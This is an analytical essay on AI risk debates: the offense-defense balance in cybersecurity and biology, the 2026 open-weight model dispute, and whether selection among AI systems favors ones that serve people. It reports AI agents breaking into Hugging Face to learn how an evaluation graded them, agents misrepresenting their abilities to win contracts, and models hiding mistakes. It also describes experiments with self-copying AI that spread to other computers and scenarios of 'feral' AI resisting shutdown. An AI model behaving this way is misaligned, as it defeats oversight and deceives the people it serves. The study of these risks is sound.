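Bostrom and *AI as Normal Technology* agree on more than their conclusions suggest. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that highly capable models will remain widely available, so it doesn't rely on keeping them from dangerous people. Bostrom wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones, which is close to Buterin's program and compatible with resilience. Their disagreement depends largely on facts that people could find out.

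The risk from a small group with a capable model depends partly on what the group still lacks. If it also needs rare materials, a well-equipped laboratory and years of practice, defenders have several chances to stop it. Guerra reports that scientists have used AI to produce novel viruses. This shows that AI can help people who already have the skills and equipment, but it doesn't show that an untrained group could do the same.

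It also matters whether small failures come before large ones. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) call the idea that they do the "continuity hypothesis" and argue that recent incidents support it. In the most prominent incident, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. The agents did little serious damage and were bad at hiding what they had done, yet the public reacted fiercely. This is evidence of early warning, but it comes from clumsy agents, and a careful person making a pathogen in secret might give no warning. Warnings also don't guarantee action. Bostrom points out that the superpowers knew about the danger of nuclear war for decades but disarmed only to a limited extent.

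The two views also differ on whether institutions can keep up. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cyberattacks and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now think it plausible that AI will upset the balance between attack and defense in cybersecurity, and they call for urgent action. This concession is significant because their case depends on people having time to adapt and using that time.

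They could lose much more of that time if AI began to automate AI research and each generation of models quickly built a better one. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that his framework holds "unless and until" such a break occurs. Kapoor and colleagues are testing how close it is by giving AI agents open-ended research projects. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, which is sensible because one result can't show how long agents will keep falling short. Suppose governments need five years to make every DNA company check its orders. The checks will come in time only if AI can't guide a novice through the rest of the work before then.

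## Attack, defense and the dispute over open-weight models

AI also helps people stop attacks. A DNA company can use it to check orders, and a bank can use it to look for flaws in its own software. The offense-defense balance compares the harm a capability lets attackers do with the harm it lets defenders prevent. Giving everyone better AI makes people safer if the balance favors defense, even when some users are hostile, and less safe if it favors offense. The balance matters most for open-weight models, because attackers and defenders can both use a published model and nobody can take it back.

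### When both sides improve

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, two researchers on AI governance, argued in 2019 that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra capability often helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Suppose a program has ten serious flaws. An attacker finds each one with probability $p$, and so does the defender, independently of him. If she fixes everything she finds, he can use a flaw only if he finds it and she doesn't. The chance that he has at least one usable flaw is

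$$1 - \bigl(1 - p(1-p)\bigr)^{10}.$$

The table also shows what happens if one in five of the flaws she finds stays open, because nobody has installed the fix.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's chance, all fixes installed | Attacker's chance, one fix in five missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

If all fixes are installed, AI that raises both sides' success at finding flaws from 10% to 50% helps the attacker, and AI that raises it from 50% to 99% helps the defender far more. But if a fifth of the fixes are not installed, the attacker nearly always gets in, however good the defender is at finding flaws. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) makes the same point about real systems, where a patch protects people only after someone has validated it and rolled it out.

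An attacker and a defender may not search for flaws independently. If both use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws. This correlation is useful in this case, because a defender who searches first removes much of what the attacker would have found. If they search at the same time, the result depends on whether the defender can install a fix before the attacker can use the flaw.

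### The race to install a fix

Suppose researchers use AI to find a serious flaw in a programming language that runs millions of websites. One fix works for every site, but each owner has to install it separately. If the flaw leaks early, attackers with AI may exploit it before the owners can update.

Publicly known cases can make defenders look more successful than they are, because researchers report the flaws they find, while attackers who find a flaw first don't announce it.

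Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the developer privately and wait for a fix before publishing. AI makes the wait more dangerous because it can help outsiders find the same flaw sooner. If a fix takes 30 days and outsiders would need 300 days on average to find the flaw, there is about a 10% chance that one of them finds it before the fix is ready. If AI cuts their average to 30 days, the chance rises to 63%. In July 2026, the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to verify AI-assisted reports of flaws and pass them to the right defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone repairs the flaws.

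Software may therefore favor attackers for some time, even if it favors defenders in the end. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) points out that an attacker needs only one success, and that defenders can't yet trust AI tools enough to use them freely in their most important systems. It cites an early poll in which experts leaned toward the view that attackers would have the advantage, at least in the short term.

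### Viruses and vaccines

One team can repair a program for millions of machines, and each machine can install the repair in minutes, but nothing like this exists for human bodies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used biology as his example in the company's July 2026 statement on open-weight models. He worries that capable models might let somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defense would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American program for Covid vaccines.

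If designing a vaccine takes two months, and trials, production and vaccination take another sixteen, a model that designs the vaccine in a day shortens the defense only from eighteen months to about sixteen. AI may speed up the later steps too, but those also need factories, volunteers and people willing to be vaccinated. Better AI on both sides could therefore keep favoring attackers in biology long after it has begun to favor defenders in software.

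It is uncertain how close this danger is. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such a result is weaker evidence than showing that a model does help, but it is a poor basis for a release that nobody can reverse. Defenses that work against any virus, such as the air filters in Buterin's d/acc program, avoid the wait for a vaccine if people install them before an outbreak.

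### The letter of July 2026

The dispute over open-weight models intensified in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones. Moonshot published its weights eleven days later. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser then accused Moonshot of building K3 by "distilling" an Anthropic model, or training K3 on that model's outputs, and that the Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions.

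On July 24, technology companies answered with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to RedMonk (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not sign at first, but Google and OpenAI did a day later. More than 270 companies and organizations had signed by August 3. The final list includes Amazon, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

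OpenAI's signature surprised some people, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both been warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. But two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson had said China's progress was no argument against openness.

Much of the letter is about competition and control. A company that runs a model on its own machines can adapt it, keep its data private and avoid depending on one provider. The signatories admit that developers can't control weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find and repair weaknesses in an open model. They also warn that a few closed models would be "single points of failure".

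The best evidence for their claim about defenders comes from the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's staff first asked commercial models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that they ran themselves, so none of the sensitive material left the company. Commey cautions that one incident can't establish how often providers' safeguards block defenders. The incident also doesn't prove that the public needs the weights, because a provider could give a vetted hospital or power company a private copy, or an emergency mode with fewer refusals.

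The signatories' comparison with open-source software is less convincing, because openness helps with faults that harm the user but does much less about uses that harm others. The owner of a web server wants the repair when volunteers fix a flaw in it, but criminals will keep using the old version of a model after researchers find a way to stop it from helping them.

Both sides also have money at stake. NVIDIA sells chips and Microsoft rents out computing power, and free models increase demand for both. Closed-model companies would gain if regulation kept free competitors out. Commey's paper describes how a company that depends on subscriptions may restrict too much, and how one that wants its model to become the standard may release too much because the harm from misuse falls on other people.

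### The case for restriction

Almost nobody openly demands a ban on open-weight models. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander looked for someone leading the push for a ban and concluded that "nobody's admitted to it". Amodei denies that Anthropic has ever wanted one, and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do little for safety, because terrorists are unlikely to be among the legitimate businesses it would restrict.

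Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with exemptions for weaker ones. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, and he would settle the question by testing. This demand is reasonable, but it doesn't address the hardest case, an open model that fails. A provider can still offer a closed model that fails to known customers under monitoring, whereas an open model has to be safe in anyone's hands. Alexander reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If failing the test means no release, mandatory testing could in effect ban the best open models. Amodei mentions research on safer ways to train open models, which might avoid this outcome.

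Tests also have limits. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Many tests examine the model as its developer trained it, but a determined user can retrain it to remove the safeguards.

A test result is also hard to interpret without something to compare it with. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging an open model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with other models, search engines and books. Zhang reports that in OpenAI's tests of its open model gpt-oss, the larger version scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory biology. But other companies' open models did about as well, so on this measure the release added little risk.

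Marginal risk is a sensible standard for judging one release, but it works poorly for a long series of them. Suppose each of ten companies publishes a model that makes an attack 10% more likely than the previous model did. Every company can truthfully say that its release changed little, but the ten releases together make the attack about 2.6 times as likely.

Alexander thinks dangerous open models will probably not last, but he would wait before campaigning against them. He argues that a campaign now would use up political influence and fail, whereas governments react strongly after a first small disaster. He expects AI to make a biological attack twice as effective before making it 1,000 times as effective, and the first few deaths to bring a ban. The ban couldn't recall existing copies, but those would be about as capable as the model that caused the small disaster. Alexander notes that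 people who download a model today can use it but can't build a better one from it. He makes an exception for an AI system that plans to take power, since it would try to give no warning.

The strongest objection he raises to his own argument is that attacks are so rare that a small one might not come in time to serve as a warning. Going from twice as effective to 1,000 times as effective takes about nine doublings, or three years if effectiveness doubles every four months. If someone attempts an attack once a year on average, the chance of no attempt in those three years is 5%. If attempts come once every five years, it is 55%. Hacking attempts happen daily, so waiting for a warning makes much more sense there than in biology.

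### Does free AI stop progress?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, objects to open-weight models mainly on economic grounds. In a post of July 17, 2026, which his critic onusoz (2026) reproduces, he calls them "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex", meaning investment in data centers and equipment. According to cloudmagazin (2026), he later said that open models spread AI about as quickly as closed ones but slow the development of better models.

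Suppose a new model costs $6 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month until a free model matches it. With a twelve-month lead, the developer makes a profit of $6 billion. With a four-month lead, it loses $2 billion, and investors who expect that loss won't fund the model. Ball fears that if private investors stop funding models, the state will provide AI as public infrastructure, which he calls "full AI communism". He recalls people lobbying him for a federal data center, costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where startups could train models and then give them away.

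Stout replies that being free doesn't make something a state service. Private companies pay for much of the work on open-source software because they earn money from products that depend on it. Linux, a free operating system, became the basis of Android and of much cloud computing. He adds that free models are little threat if customers still pay for the best ones, and that customers who switch have decided the best models aren't worth the price.

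Linux is good evidence that private companies can supply a free product. Stout's argument about customers is weaker. A customer who switches to a free copy judges today's model and has no reason to consider whether anyone will finance the next one. This is the usual problem with public goods, and patents exist to deal with it. Linux also grew from many small contributions, whereas somebody has to pay for a large training run all at once. On the other hand, onusoz objects that open sharing of knowledge accelerates progress more than anything else. Ball leaves this benefit out of the argument, though researchers can study and build on a published model in ways a closed one doesn't allow.

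It's also unclear who will keep funding open models. Ball thinks Chinese companies publish theirs partly because few people would pay for a model that is behind the leaders. If so, they may stop once they catch up. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) similarly predicts that the leaders of open laboratories, though sincere, would probably publish less if keeping the weights private became profitable. A user who counts on a permanent supply of new open models is therefore relying on other people's business strategies, though she can keep the copies she already has.

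If Ball is right that open models slow development, someone who thinks defenders need more time might welcome that. Ball wrote that models like K3 make the world only "a bit more dangerous", though he expects later ones to make a noticeable difference.

### Whom a restriction delays

A restriction protects people only if it delays attackers more than it hampers defenders. A foreign intelligence agency that can't buy access to a model may steal it, distill it or use another country's, but a hospital with two people in its IT department will do none of these. Commey's model of welfare relies on this difference.

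It has three groups: sophisticated adversaries, defenders, and opportunists who attack only when it is easy. If a laboratory withholds its model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per year, so the chance that a member of the group still has none after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. If having the model counts as 1, an immediate release would add capability of $e^{-\lambda t}$ at that date, because the other members would have found a substitute anyway. Commey's baseline rates give the following results after one year.

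| Group | Rate per year | Has a substitute anyway | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | about 0 | almost none | nearly 1 |

Release adds more capability to defenders (0.50 units) than to the sophisticated adversaries a government fears most (0.39). If a unit prevents as much harm in a defender's hands as it causes in such an adversary's, the net benefit is $0.50 - 0.39 = 0.11$. But opportunists gain almost a full unit. If they do even 0.3 times as much harm with it, the net benefit falls to $0.11 - 0.30 = -0.19$, and restriction is better than release. If defenders are also twice as effective, because many of them protect systems that no central team knows about, the net benefit is about $+0.31$ and release is better. A large enough irreversible loss would still make restriction the better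 choice.

Other rates can also change which group gains more from release. If defenders find substitutes quickly ($\lambda = 1.5$) and adversaries find them slowly ($\lambda = 0.2$), adversaries gain 0.82 from release and defenders gain only 0.22.

Opportunists matter more over longer periods. After three years at the baseline rates, release adds 0.06 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.12 for defenders, but nearly 1 for opportunists, unless another company has published a similar model by then. Hardware limits how many opportunists could use a published model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips to run K3, which excludes most people unless they rent access from a company that has them. Smaller open models run on an ordinary computer, but they are usually weaker.

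Commey then compares four release policies. The welfare figures in the table are on an arbitrary scale, so only the differences between them matter.

| Policy | What the laboratory does | Welfare at baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Keeps the weights, monitors users and can cut them off | −1.459 |
| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders early access, then publishes the weights | −1.067 |
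| Open weights with safeguards | Publishes at once, with default refusals that experts can remove | −1.112 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes at once, with few refusals | −1.955 |

In this model, safeguards are still worth having even though sophisticated adversaries remove them. Commey assumes that they deter 62% of opportunists' misuse but make defenders' work 13% less effective.

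The defender-first window works only if defenders put the model to use before adversaries find a substitute and before publication. If defenders do so at rate $\mu$ and the window lasts $\tau$ years, the chance of this is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right),$$

where $\lambda_S$ is the adversaries' rate. With the baseline values of 2.5 and 0.95, a one-month window succeeds 18% of the time and a six-month window 60%. The best window in Commey's calculation, 1.72 years, succeeds 72% of the time. If defenders are slow ($\mu = 0.5$) and adversaries fast ($\lambda_S = 4$), a full year gives only an 11% chance, and no window can do better than 1 in 9.

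Commey makes clear that all these inputs are illustrative, so the ranking is not evidence for any policy. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, open weights with safeguards came first in 43.6%, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. But these shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs. Controlled access came first in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. It also came first in 38.2% of cases when the harm done by opportunists was in the highest quarter of its range, compared with 2.5% when it was in the lowest.

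Two of the assumptions are especially questionable. The model assumes that openness has larger everyday benefits, which accounts for part of its success. It also takes the expected loss from a catastrophe as an input, set at 0.38 in the baseline for open weights with safeguards. Raising that loss above about 0.73 would make the policy score worse than controlled access, although a defender-first window would still score better than both. The baseline figure might be too high for an AI system that mainly finds software flaws and far too low for one that could help start a pandemic, and a government can't use the model to determine the right figure.

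### What governments have done

American policy in late 2026 was stricter with closed models than with open ones. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that on June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. The Next Web points out that Anthropic protested that the same capability was widely available elsewhere, an argument much like the one in the July letter. The government could act this quickly only because the models were closed.

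In August the White House showed companies a voluntary plan for testing advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the unpublished plan exempted open-weight models, citing three people familiar with it. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) added that open models might face review later if their capabilities jumped. The exemption makes some sense while open models are less capable. But the government would test a dangerous ability when it first appears in a closed model, which the provider can withdraw, and might not test it when it later appears in an open model, which nobody can withdraw. An article in Tech Policy Press takes a middle position, arguing that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that their developers should have to reduce risks like everyone else.

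The US government had not imposed the proposed sanctions by mid-October. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that it had not put Chinese open-weight companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies, and had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation. It was relying on narrower measures, including limits on what government agencies may buy.

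A ban would also face legal obstacles. Stout explains that an Entity List designation doesn't stop an American from downloading a public file, that export rules generally don't cover freely published software, and that the main law on emergency economic powers exempts informational materials. He would rather require companies that provide access to models to watch for abuse, because they can see accounts, payments and patterns of use. This could work for a model as large as K3, which most people would have to rent, but not for a small model that someone runs at home.

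China encourages open models but insists on control. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and for AI to remain secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. China's rules for public AI services at home include security assessments, but they give the government no power over copies of models abroad. The rules Zhang describes in Europe and California are mainly duties to document and disclose risks.

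Neither government alone can give defenders much of a head start. American limits on chip exports may slow the training of China's next model, but they can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyberattack and defense skills. The institute's figure for 2025 was six to ten months. For now, this lag is an unplanned defender-first window. At Commey's baseline rates, a window of four to seven months succeeds 50% to 63% of the time, and only for defenders the closed provider admits on the first day.

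## Whether selection favors AI systems that serve people

Users and providers influence future AI models by keeping and copying some systems and dropping others. People who expect AI use to work like a market count on this selection to remove bad systems.

### Profit without a plan

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian explained how firms could seem to maximize profit even if none of them knew how. Firms that lose money close, while those that make a profit, perhaps by luck, survive and attract imitators. In his example, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has filling stations. Before long, everyone still driving is on that road, though nobody knew about the stations in advance.

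A firm needs only some profit to survive, so a mediocre one can last if its rivals are worse. Survival also shows only that a firm met the test it faced, and meeting that test may not lead to the outcome people want.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested this kind of selection on twenty AI agents. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, they answered an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When one went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent that had a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors.

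In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for a wrong answer. In another, they paid nothing for mistakes but one unit for each token they wrote. In a third version, with no money, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. Nobody told the agents about these rules, and they got no feedback.

| Rule | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
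|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

An agent that is fined for wrong answers breaks even if it is right 80% of the time. When agents pay for tokens, one that writes 309 a round loses 209 units each time and goes bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that writes fewer than 100 makes a profit even if all its answers are wrong. The instructions that survived under this rule included "You are a silent calculator". Accuracy collapsed because the model needs to write out its steps to get such problems right. In eight of the ten runs where agents paid for tokens, all the final agents descended from a single original agent.

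Accuracy also seemed to rise when removal was random, though the change wasn't statistically significant. The rewording may itself produce more careful instructions, so selection may not explain all of the improvement in the market with fines.

The market that charged for tokens had no customers who checked the answers. A shop that used these agents for its accounts would soon notice that 90% of the sums were wrong. The experiment is more relevant to work that people rarely check. Pilgrim and colleagues also point out that most real AI systems face pressure to use fewer tokens. Customers can also reward the wrong thing, as when they choose the model that flatters them.

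### The argument that selection will favor selfish AI

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition will produce AI systems that harm people, even if most developers want the opposite. He started from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970, none of which requires DNA: individuals must vary, they must pass on their traits, and some traits must help them survive and multiply.

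Hendrycks argued that AI meets all three conditions for natural selection. Systems vary because companies build different ones and adapt them to different tasks. Developers carry over features of earlier systems into later ones, which is a form of inheritance. And some systems attract more users and imitators than others, so their features spread.

Variation may be the weakest of the three. A post on the forum LessWrong, *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026), argues that developers will try only a tiny fraction of possible designs, because computing is expensive and new models build on old ones. Limited variety weakens selection, but it also leaves fewer alternatives if the existing models share a bad trait.

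We can't tell from the conditions alone which traits will spread. Hendrycks expected selfish ones, by which he meant traits that help a system spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends anything. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also cheat when cheating is profitable. If it earns more, its company grows and rivals copy it. Competition also pushes companies to give agents more decisions and check fewer of them, so human preferences have less influence on which systems spread. Animals often help relatives, or partners who can return the favor, but Hendrycks doubted that kinship or reciprocity would make highly advanced AI systems help people.

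Whether cheating is profitable depends on the law and how often courts catch cheats. If breaking a rule earns $10,000 and getting caught costs $100,000, the less scrupulous agent has an advantage only when the chance of getting caught is below 10%. Better enforcement can reverse that advantage, so competition doesn't have to favor selfish agents, though it does where victims can't discover the harm or the people responsible can't pay for it.

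### Breeding and running wild

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they have, yet people have bred many of them to be gentle and obedient. A dog that attacks people usually isn't allowed to breed. The conditions cover both breeding and blind natural selection, but Hendrycks's conclusion about selfishness relies on what blind selection tends to produce.

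On this view, the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. A company decided to train and release GPT-5; the model didn't emerge from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. The company had reason to reject a model that customers would find deceitful or hostile. Human control doesn't make the result safe, though. Just as some people breed dogs to fight, an army may want an AI system that is good at killing.

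Boudry and Friederich answer the point about competition with the example of aviation, where flying became much safer over decades of competition between airlines. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But plane crashes are hard to hide and kill the airline's own customers, and regulators set standards for every airline. The example therefore supports competition under good rules, but it is weaker evidence about AI whose harms are hard to see or fall on strangers.

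They concede that AI systems could become selfish and resist attempts to switch them off if the systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for resources over many generations. This would be like a domestic animal "going feral".

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think that this danger is closer. In an April 2026 PNAS article, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where systems spread in an open environment that nobody controls. Boudry discusses their examples of both in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* In Tierra, an old simulation, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and some became parasites on others. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model writes new versions of a coding agent, and the versions that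 do well on tests become parents of further versions. Müller, Szathmáry and Steels see this as a step toward an ecosystem, but Boudry reasonably objects that people still choose the tests.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that breeding itself can fail. Farmers bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait makes an animal harder to control. Developers breed AI for intelligence, which could help a system deceive them or escape. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming any harder to control. But an agent that runs a business, unlike a chess program, has to persuade people and find its way around computer networks, so the skills developers select for are much closer to the ones it would need to escape.

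No single party controls selection among open-weight models. Boudry compares this to the many breeders who produced different kinds of dogs, and argues that the varied tastes of the people doing the selecting make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. This is a good reason to doubt that one bad type will take over everywhere, but it is less reassuring about harm from a few lineages that criminals breed on purpose.

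Attempts to remove systems that have escaped can make the survivors harder to remove. Suppose each cleanup deletes 99% of the unauthorized copies of an agent, but only half of the copies of a rare variant that starts as one in 10,000. The variant's share of the survivors is 0.5% after one cleanup, 20% after two and 93% after three. If the survivors can copy themselves, defenders soon face mostly the resistant kind. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of the PNAS article by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares this to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics.

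Boudry accepts this and thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has never ended in catastrophe. The comparison is weaker than it looks because most computer viruses have no source of variation, as he and Friederich note in their paper, so antivirus companies have mainly fought programs that people had to redesign by hand.

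The two sides disagree most about how near the danger is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and in which language models broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. But a system that can copy itself and pass on its changes can evolve without people choosing which versions get copied.

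Their main remedy is complete central human control over the reproduction of AI systems. This is hard to reconcile with open-weight models. A central authority would also have to choose models by testing them, so a flaw in its tests would affect every approved model. Boudry supports a much narrower rule, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. People could still copy a model for ordinary use, though the ban couldn't guarantee that no agent ever escapes.

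### What breeders can't see

Müller and colleagues also warn that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behavior, and may therefore miss rare but catastrophic faults. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that people bred animals successfully for thousands of years without understanding genes. But breeders could watch a dog for years before breeding from it, and they didn't rely on dogs to select the next generation.

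Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, examine what happens when AI helps make its own successors and buyers can't see exactly what they are getting. In their model, profit-maximizing firms own machines that run on AI and electricity. The machines wear out, and every new machine gets a copy of the AI that made it. A firm chooses how much electricity its machine gets, and the AI divides the output between new machines and goods that people want. An AI of type $h$ first makes $h$ new machines, then uses any remaining output for goods.

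Suppose that the supply of electricity is fixed, that one unit of output makes one machine, and that $H$ machines together produce

$$\frac{900H}{H+100}\ \text{units of output}.$$

With 200 machines, total output is 600. If each machine makes one replacement and two units of goods, people get 400 units of goods, the most this economy can provide.

Now a small copying error gives one of the 200 machines an AI with $h = 1.1$. This AI makes 1.9 units of goods, 5% less than the others, but 1.1 copies of itself. If firms can't tell it from the others and keep running all their machines, the following happens.

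| Generation | Variant's share of machines | Goods for people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 400 |
| 40 | 19% | 390 |
| 56 | 51% | 295 |
| 66 | 73% | 15 |

For 40 generations people hardly notice a loss. But as the machines multiply, each gets less electricity and produces less, and the variant always makes its copies first. Eventually there are 800 machines, each producing only enough to replace itself, and people get nothing.

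A profit-maximizing firm doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose a machine costs one unit and the electricity to run it costs two. An ordinary machine earns two units from goods and one from the new machine it builds, while the variant earns 1.9 from goods and 1.1 from its copies, so the firm breaks even with either. If buyers could recognize the variant and refused to pay for its copies, it would earn only 1.9, less than the cost of its electricity, and the firm would switch it off.

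Ely and Szentes prove that if buyers can see exactly which AI each machine has, every competitive equilibrium is efficient. Some of these equilibria are also stable, meaning that a small number of variants can't spread. For this to hold, copies of a variant have to sell below the normal price, since otherwise the variant will spread even if everyone can see it.

If buyers can't see the AI at all, there are two kinds of equilibrium, an efficient one and one in which machines make only more machines. Only the second is stable. By the main theorem, the same is true whenever buyers' information is even slightly imperfect.

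This surprising result depends on the smallest deviations. Suppose that buyers see how many new machines each machine has made, but with a random error $X$ between $-a$ and $a$. Since an ordinary machine makes one, any reading up to $1+a$ could come from an ordinary machine. Even if firms scrap all the new machines that come with a higher reading, a variant's numbers multiply each generation by at least

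$$h \times \Pr(X \le 1 + a - h).$$

The table shows the result if the error is at most 0.05, larger errors are steadily less likely than smaller ones, and firms scrap everything they catch.

| Extra copies the variant makes | Chance that firms catch it | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | −1.0% |
| 0.25% | 0.125% | +0.12% |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | +0.08% |

Halving the variant's advantage cuts the chance of catching it by three-quarters. A small enough deviation therefore always gains more from its extra copies than it loses to detection.

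The theorem gives no timescale for this. The variant with 0.25% extra copies would need about 5,500 generations to grow from one in 1,000 machines to half of them. If the largest error were half as big, even the fastest-growing variant would need about 22,000 generations. Better monitoring can't make the efficient equilibrium stable in this model, but it can give people a lot of time to redesign the machines. How much time depends on how quickly AI produces new generations.

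The result also requires errors to become vanishingly rare as they approach the maximum size. If every error between −0.05 and 0.05 were equally likely, firms would catch 1% of the machines from a variant with 0.1% extra copies, and the variant would shrink. Ely and Szentes exclude this case by assuming that the probability of an error changes smoothly.

Buyers in the model also judge each machine by a single reading. If they knew that 10,000 machines had the same AI, they could average the readings, and the typical error would fall to about 0.0002, making an excess of 0.1% easy to see. A register of which AI systems descend from which would therefore help more than a slightly better test of each one.

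Today's providers have a simpler protection. They can install every copy from the same master file, so a faulty copy doesn't pass on its fault. The model fits better if AI designs and trains its own successors, because there may then be no master to compare them with. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this case by replacing random mutations with deliberate design, which could change a system far more in one generation than a copying error does.

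### How to tell which kind of selection is at work

Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it can be measured. The clearest sign of an ecosystem would be copies of an AI system that keep multiplying even though no person or company chose to run them. If those copies also passed on changes that helped them spread, they would meet all of Lewontin's conditions without a breeder. Experiments have shown that AI can copy itself, but the evidence so far doesn't show lineages evolving this way. Companies still decide which leading models to train and release.

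It is harder to tell whether these breeders are getting the traits they want. Boudry argues that models gain nothing from deception, because it doesn't affect whether anyone copies them, and developers retrain models they catch deceiving people. But a model that hides its mistakes well may attract customers, and a developer can't retrain it for a fault nobody has found. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents competing for contracts learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. Those agents changed by rewriting their own instructions, not through selection, but the experiment still shows that deception can help sellers win contracts when buyers can't check their claims.

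A provider could test this with two versions of a model that do equally good work, where one admits its mistakes and the other hides them. Some customers would choose between them after ordinary use, and the provider would tell the others about the difference before they chose. Suppose that 60% of the uninformed customers keep the version that hides its mistakes, but only 20% of the informed ones do. The market would be selecting a trait that most customers reject once they know about it. If 60% of both groups kept that version, customers would be getting what they chose, though the version could still harm other people.

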